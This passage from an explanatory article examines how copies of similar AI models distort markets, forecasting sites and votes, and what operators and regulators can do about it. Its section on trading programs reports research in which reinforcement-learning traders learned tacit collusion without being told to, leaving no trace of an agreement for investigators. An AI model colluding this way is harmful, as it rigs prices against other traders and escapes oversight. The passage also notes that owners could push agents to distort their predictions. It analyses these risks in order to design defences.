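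In markets with six copies of one model, the price stayed at or very near 60 for GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash. Five models produced bubbles, meaning the price stayed above 300 for at least three rounds. Four of them, including OpenAI's o3, did so in every run. The other seven models avoided bubbles, but most of their agents made biased forecasts. In the original experiment, people produced bubbles in five of six markets.

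More reasoning didn't always help. Qwen3-14B created bubbles with reasoning on but not with it off. Saxena and colleagues suggest that a model creates bubbles only if it can extrapolate a trend but can't work out the true value.

Bubbles formed in 26 of 50 markets with six different models, though only two of those models create bubbles when all the participants are copies of the same model. The models that forecast a price of 60 among their own copies stopped doing so once prices started to rise, because that forecast no longer earned them anything. When Gemini 3 Flash joined five copies of Qwen3-14B, it began to predict what the others would forecast. It earned 536 points a round, more than its rivals, and made the price swings larger. GPT-5 Mini followed the trend more cautiously, earned 320 points a round and made the swings smaller.

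Some of the agents in these mixed markets knew the true value and had a good reason not to use it, so the bubbles don't come from a blind spot that all the models share. The design makes this worse than in most real markets, since agents can't bet against a bubble and one accurate forecaster has only a sixth of the influence on the price. Prediction markets have some protection against this, because a trader who is right can wait until the contract pays out. A share has no payout date, so an agent that knows it is overpriced may do better by guessing what other agents will pay next week.

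Prices also went wrong in a third experiment, which had neither news nor bubbles. In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026) gave 11 buyers and 11 sellers private limits between $0.75 and $3.25, under which an efficient market makes six trades a round at about $2. People came close to this in Vernon Smith's 1962 experiment, where prices by the fifth round typically differed from the efficient price by only 3.5%. The figure was 12% for GPT-5.4 mini, 16% for GPT-5.4 and 28% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, averaged over ten runs each.

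GPT-5.4 agents made the fewest trades, between two and four a round. They kept improving their offers by one cent and waiting for the other side to give in, until the round ended. In the fifth round they achieved 67% of the possible gains from trade, compared with 91% for the smaller GPT-5.4 mini. Gode and Sunder had earlier found that random bidders did almost as well as people.

The result may partly reflect the 300-turn limit, since a longer round would have given GPT-5.4 agents more time to trade. Still, it shows another way copies of a model can fail together. One stubborn trader does little harm among people who are eager to trade, but when all the buyers and sellers are equally stubborn, few trades happen and outsiders can learn little from the price.

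### Programs that learn to hold back

Trading programs can also keep information out of a price because this earns them more. Suppose two traders both know that a share priced at $10.00 is worth $10.90. Each share they buy raises the price by a tenth of a cent, and both pay the final price.

| | Shares each buys | Final price | Profit each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each maximises its own profit | 300 | $10.60 | $90 |
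| Both hold back | 225 | $10.45 | $101 |

Both traders earn more by holding back, and the price then reveals only half of what they know instead of two thirds. Members of a human cartel would have to agree to hold back. If one trader cheated and bought about 338 shares, it would earn $114 and the other would earn $76.

In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulated traders to test whether programs would learn such restraint without an agreement. The traders used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and repeats those that earned the most. According to Bloomberg Law's *Wharton Experiment Finds ‘Dumb’ AI Bots Collude to Rig Markets* (2025), the programs formed cartels without being told to, even when their programming was fairly simple.

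If both programs happen to settle on orders of 225 shares, both do well and have little reason to change. One of them might find that larger orders earn more, but if the other responds by buying more as well, the gain soon disappears. A program that has stopped experimenting never finds the gain at all. The programs exchange no messages, so an investigator looking for evidence of an agreement would find none.

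Adding traders makes a price more informative only if they compete. In the example, ten competing traders would move the price 91% of the way to the true value. Ten traders who held back to maximise their joint profit would still move it only halfway. The higher profits might attract more research, as in Grossman and Stiglitz's model, but the price would reveal less of what that research found.

The finding may not carry over to language models, because a language model that reads an announcement and places an order hasn't learned from thousands of rounds against the same rivals, as these programs did. Struski and colleagues also warn against inferring collusion from prices alone. Other researchers have treated high prices and one-cent undercutting as signs of collusion, but the agents Struski and colleagues tested undercut each other by a cent and still failed to reach the efficient price,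 apparently without colluding. The risk of collusion will be greater if owners train their agents directly on trading profits, because language models would then get the same kind of feedback that taught the simpler programs to hold back.

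## Rules that keep a mechanism informative

The operator of a vote, forecasting site or market decides how much each participant counts, what participants see before they answer, and what to pay them for. The operator can't change how AI developers train their models, but each of these choices affects how much harm participants that are similar to one another can do.

### Publishing the effective number

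When a site shows 300 forecasts in agreement, readers can't tell whether the forecasters hold 300 separate opinions or two. The operator can estimate the number from questions that have resolved. In this invented record, 1 marks a wrong answer.

| Question | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
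| Forecaster B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Forecaster C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each forecaster is wrong on 40% of questions, so two with independent errors would both be wrong on 16%, and the variance of each forecaster's errors is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. A and B are both wrong on 30% of questions, which gives a correlation of (0.30 − 0.16)/0.24, or 0.58. In each of the other two pairs, both forecasters are wrong on 20% of questions, which gives a correlation of 0.17. The average correlation is 0.31, so the effective number of independent forecasters is 3/(1 + 2 × 0.31), or about 1.9.

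Ten questions are too few for a reliable estimate. Kohli recalculated the effective number of the nine-judge panel on random subsets of the 1,000 items. The estimate stabilized at 200 to 300 items and was much more precise by 500. With all 1,000, the 95% range was 2.07 to 2.31. If that range narrows with the square root of the sample size, 100 items would give roughly 1.9 to 2.6, which is enough to tell two opinions from nine. Participants who are rarely wrong need a longer record, because someone who is right 98% of the time makes only six mistakes in 300 questions.

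Kohli recommends caution when the effective number of judges is less than half the actual number. This is a poor threshold because it becomes stricter as judges are added. Nine judges fall below it if their correlation exceeds 0.125, but a hundred do so at just over 0.01. Kohli's own human annotators, ten per question, fall below it on two of the three datasets. Comparing the judges with people who answered the same questions is more useful, especially for forecasts, where the shared outcome alone makes errors look correlated.

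In a market, the operator also has to allow for unequal stakes. If participants' weights add up to 1 and S is the sum of their squares, the effective number is

1/(S + (1 − S)ρ).

Suppose one of 100 traders holds half the money and the others share the rest equally. Even if their errors are independent, their effective number is only about 4. Begin and colleagues urge trading platforms to monitor this number, though they treat it as an approximation because a price isn't exactly a weighted average.

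The effective number is a bad target because an owner can raise it by turning up an agent's temperature, which also makes the agent less accurate. Kohli also found that removing Gemini 2.5 Pro slightly lowered the panel's effective number but raised its accuracy by 1.3 points. An operator should therefore publish the effective number next to the group's accuracy but not use it to choose participants.

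### Counting copies once

Publishing the number warns readers but doesn't change the combined answer. An operator can improve the answer by averaging all the copies of a model and counting the result as one participant. In the earlier example, the combined answer of 50 people and 450 identical copies of an AI forecaster was typically off by 9.0 points. If the copies count as one participant, the typical error falls to 2.8 points.

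This rule can also give a good forecaster too little weight. In the version where the people share an error of 10 points and the AI doesn't, the pool is off by 10.2 points if the AI counts as one person and by 7.2 if it gets half the total weight. So the operator should merge the copies first and then set weights from track records.

Measured similarity is a better guide than developer for deciding which judges to merge. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each of the seven model families, the effective number of judges was 1.93, lower than the 2.09 of an average seven-judge panel. Each of the three most similar pairs combined judges from different developers. The most similar pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a correlation of 0.60.

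Agreement between different models is better evidence that an answer is right than agreement between copies of one model. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) describes a test in which one model wrote 12 answers to each problem. Picking the answer that other models agreed on beat picking the model's own most common answer on all seven benchmarks, by 0.5 to 20 points, though the 2.6-point gain on graduate-level science questions could be chance.

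To merge copies, the operator must know which model each participant uses. Begin and colleagues suggest that platforms consider requiring disclosure. A broker that supplies the agents itself, as Robinhood does, already knows. Elsewhere the operator must rely on what owners report, and owners gain influence by lying. Aldridge notes that AI agents have had an identity protocol since 2025, but an agent's identity doesn't reveal which model it runs. An operator can also look for accounts that make nearly identical mistakes over hundreds of questions. Such mistakes are evidence of a shared model but not proof, since models from Google and Writer also made almost identical errors.

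One person may also open many accounts, which adds influence in a vote but not, by itself, in a market. If every account has one vote, a person with 51 accounts can outvote 50 people with no more effort than opening the accounts. Moving an LMSR price from 0.60 to 0.80 with b = 100 costs about $69 whether one account buys all the shares or a hundred accounts split them, because the cost depends only on the total number of shares sold.

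Traders who are often wrong lose the money that gives them influence. In tests by Begin and colleagues, nine of ten agents in each group were told to work against the truth. The market was right 59.6% of the time, compared with 44.0% for a debate among such agents.

However, requiring traders to stake money doesn't protect a market against copies of a model that belong to different people. If a thousand customers each give the same model $100, a single opinion has $100,000 behind it. Limiting each person to one account wouldn't help, because the accounts already belong to different people.

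### Stakes that depend on having an advantage

Two copies of a model may also have different information because their owners gave them different data. Merging them would obscure the answer from the copy that has the right data. The wagering mechanism that Luo and colleagues published in July 2026 instead lets participants show how much weight they should get.

1. Each participant submits a forecast and a stake.
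2. The operator averages the forecasts, using the stakes as weights.
3. Once the outcome is known, the operator scores each forecast. With the settings in the main experiments, a yes-or-no forecast scores 1 minus its Brier score.
4. The operator compares each participant's score with the score of everyone else's stake-weighted average forecast.
5. The participant receives its stake multiplied by its lead, minus half the square of the stake. If it trails, it pays.

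Suppose the others' average forecast is 0.60 and one participant believes the chance is 0.90. If the event happens, this participant scores 0.99 and the others 0.84, a lead of 0.15. If it doesn't, the scores are 0.19 and 0.64, a deficit of 0.45. The participant therefore expects a lead of 0.9 × 0.15 − 0.1 × 0.45, or 0.09. With these settings, the most profitable stake equals the expected lead. A participant who expects to trail does best to stake nothing.

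An older mechanism of this kind gave participants a reason to stake either nothing or as much as the rules allowed. In the new one, the stake rises in proportion to the participant's expected advantage. Luo and colleagues also prove that an honest forecast is a participant's best choice, whatever the others do. The operator may have to subsidise the payments, but its maximum loss per question doesn't grow with the number of participants.

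In the experiments, a small neural network used each model's internal activity to set the stake. The network learned from past payouts, while the model stayed unchanged. The first two rows of the table use copies of one medical model, and only one copy received the relevant research abstract for each question. The other rows use four different models with no extra information.

| Accuracy | Plain average | Average weighted by stakes | Best single participant |
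|---|---|---|---|
| 4 copies, one informed | 71.7% | 87.0% | 87.6% |
| 8 copies, one informed | 67.2% | 87.1% | 87.6% |
| 4 models, medical exam questions | 76.5% | 81.2% | 79.8% |
| 4 models, general exam questions | 85.2% | 86.8% | 87.2% |
| 4 models, science questions | 87.4% | 89.9% | 90.4% |

The mechanism nearly always identified the copy that had read the abstract. When the models were different and none had private information, it did about as well as the best model, and the operator didn't need to know which model was best.

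Weighting forecasts by confidence alone would not have been a good substitute for weighting them by stakes. In an artificial forecasting task, the evidence often made the informed copy less certain. With four copies, weighting by confidence put 44% of the probability on the wrong outcomes, compared with 33% for a plain average and only 9% for weighting by stakes. With twelve copies, the figure for stakes rose to 24%. The informed copy always staked the most, so the increase must have come from the combined small stakes of the other eleven.

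The same thing happens with copies that share a mistake. Suppose nine copies forecast 0.90, one dissenter forecasts 0.30, and everyone correctly anticipates the others' forecasts and stakes. If each then chooses its most profitable stake, the dissenter gets 39% of the weight instead of the 10% it would have in a plain average. Against 99 copies, it gets 20% instead of 1%. The copies' combined influence still grows with their number, but more slowly. The proofs also cover only participants who act alone, so they don't rule out an owner profiting by coordinating many accounts.

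Staking helps only if at least one participant disagrees for a good reason, so it does nothing when everyone is confidently wrong together. If all the forecasts are 0.90, nobody has a lead. The best stake is then zero, and the operator has no weights to use. Participants who stake anyway lose half the square of their stake, whether they are all right or all wrong.

### Answers that are more popular than predicted

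Sometimes a few voters know the truth and also know that most people don't. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) describes a method for identifying their answer. Each voter answers the question and predicts how others will answer. The operator then picks the answer that gets more votes than predicted.

Their best-known example asks whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. The capital is Harrisburg. Suppose 65 of 100 people say yes and expect 90% of the group to agree. The other 35 say no but expect 70% to say yes, because they know the mistake is common. The average prediction is 0.65 × 90% + 0.35 × 70%, or 83% yes. Only 65% said yes, so the correct answer, "no", is surprisingly popular.

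The proof uses two possible worlds. In the real one, Philadelphia is not the capital, but 60% of people say it is. In the other, it is the capital, and 90% say so. Voters know these percentages but not which world they live in, so they predict a yes vote between 60% and 90%. The actual vote is 60%, lower than they predicted, which shows that Philadelphia is not the capital. With ideal voters and a large enough group, the method always picks the answer that the group's evidence best supports.

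In tests with people, Prelec and colleagues' "surprisingly popular" method made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting across 490 questions. The reduction was 48% on state capitals but only 14% on general knowledge. The method doesn't need a resolved outcome, so it suits questions that no later event will settle, where staking can't be used.

Tests with language models have been disappointing:

- Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, tried it on five open models and found no consistent gain. When they applied it to repeated answers from a single model on 100 factual questions, accuracy was within about two points of a majority vote, well within chance. Their accounts of a separate set of 35 expert questions contradict each other and are best ignored.
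- Liu, in *Bayesian Truth Serum for LLMs?*, had four models judge 871 code-review items. The method was about one point less accurate than majority voting, although its confidence was better matched to its accuracy.
- Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, simulated four voters who were right 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of the time. A majority vote was right 85.1% of the time and the surprisingly popular answer 79.9%.

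Ai and colleagues calculated predictions of the vote from how often voters had agreed in the past, instead of asking voters for them. This can fail, as in their example where two voters are always right and two guess at random. When both guessers choose the wrong answer, the vote is tied two to two. Because the two good voters have always agreed, the calculation predicts 2.33 votes for the right answer. It gets only two, so the wrong answer is surprisingly popular and wins.

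They therefore reversed the adjustment, which beat majority voting by 0.5 to 1.1 points on three real datasets. Their proof assumes that models err independently once the right answer is fixed. Real models don't meet this assumption, but the tests also covered groups that included two models from the same family.

The original method needs a minority that knows the answer and expects the majority to get it wrong. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found that language models predict what other models will say much better than they judge what is true, so the models meet only half of the method's requirements. They suggest instead using the predictions to flag questions that need a search or a human check.

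The method might work better with a mixed crowd, because a person who knows an unpublished fact can ask one model and learn what the others will say. Suppose 90 copies of a model vote yes and predict a 95% yes vote, while ten informed people vote no and predict a 90% yes vote. The average prediction is 94.5% yes but the actual vote is 90%, so "no" wins because it got more votes than predicted. But if the copies' owner tells them to predict only 50%, the average prediction drops to 54% and "yes" wins easily. Prelec and colleagues propose scoring the predictions for accuracy to discourage this, which would help only if the owner cares more about the score than the result.

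### Paying for what is new

All these methods use only what participants already know. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues conclude that a group of models needs outside evidence or real differences in training to become more truthful. An operator can encourage participants to bring in outside evidence by rewarding them for improving the group's answer instead of for their own accuracy.

A market that uses the logarithmic market scoring rule (LMSR) already rewards traders only for improving on the current price. With the liquidity parameter b set to 100, a trader who moves the price from 0.50 to 0.80 gains $47 if the event happens and loses $92 if it doesn't. A copy of that trader that arrives next with the same estimate has no reason to trade and earns nothing, whereas an accuracy leaderboard would give both the same score.

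The operator's choice of b also limits how much traders will spend on research. Someone who learns the answer for certain while the price is 0.50 can earn at most b log 2, the operator's maximum loss, so with b = 100 nobody would spend more than $69 on finding out. To make $10,000 of research worthwhile, the operator must set b to at least 14,400 and be willing to lose $10,000. Even then, an agent that recognises the researcher's first small trades can take part of the reward, and several agents may pay for the same research.

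Forecasting sites can imitate the market by scoring each forecast against the group's forecast just before it. They must penalize forecasts that make the group's forecast worse as well as reward those that improve it. Otherwise, an owner with two accounts can spoil the group's forecast with one, repair it with the other, and collect the reward for the repair. Under a logarithmic market scoring rule (LMSR), the first account would lose exactly what the second gained.

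Another option is to collect everyone's judgment before showing anyone the crowd's. This stops participants from copying the published forecast, but it also stops them from learning from each other. In the example of the product sold in three countries, sealed estimates would leave the answer at 0.25. A better design starts with a sealed round, then lets participants see the results and revise. The operator can keep both sets of forecasts so readers can see how much of the final agreement was there at the start.

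The stock exchange version of the sealed round is the batch auction. It collects orders over a short interval and fills them all at one price. It is mainly meant to remove the advantage of being slightly faster, and it delays price updates. According to Aldridge, when Taiwan's exchange switched from batches to continuous trading in 2020, share prices of small and medium-sized companies became more efficient. A European review of periodic auctions found that 99.9% of the orders were tied to prices from other venues. Sealing orders doesn't produce independent judgments if participants bring in a price from elsewhere.

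### What regulators have done

International regulators have recognised the risk posed by similar AI models but have mostly worked on measuring it. In a 2024 report, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial authorities across countries, named market correlations as one of the main AI-related vulnerabilities, along with dependence on outside suppliers, cyber risks and weak control of models.

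In October 2025 the Financial Stability Board (FSB) followed up with advice on monitoring (FSB, 2025). The report sets out direct and indirect indicators of AI use and examines how far financial firms rely on a few suppliers that would be hard to replace. Insurance Journal's *AI's Growth Leaves Financial Regulators Struggling to Catch Up* (2025) quotes the report, which lists market correlations among the risks that are "particularly difficult to monitor", partly because data are limited. A-Team Insight, a trade publication, adds that the FSB planned to look more closely at algorithmic trading and at areas where market behavior may become correlated.

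Counting suppliers will reveal only part of the problem, because models from different developers could still make similar mistakes. Regulators would learn more from order records that name the model behind each trade.

Work in 2026 has focused more on individual firms. Regulation Tomorrow's *FSB consults on sound practices for responsible adoption of AI* (2026) describes 12 practices, proposed in June, for how firms should govern, develop and deploy AI. A firm could presumably follow all of them and still hold the same shares as its rivals because their models give the same answers.

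In August the FSB's chair, Andrew Bailey, wrote to G20 finance ministers and central bank governors about the most advanced AI models. The summary of his letter (FSB, 2026) emphasizes cyberattacks rather than similar trading, but it also reports concern about rising leverage in bond and equity markets. In August 2007, leverage forced funds with overlapping holdings to sell. Limiting borrowing would reduce that danger even if regulators didn't know which AI models the funds were using.
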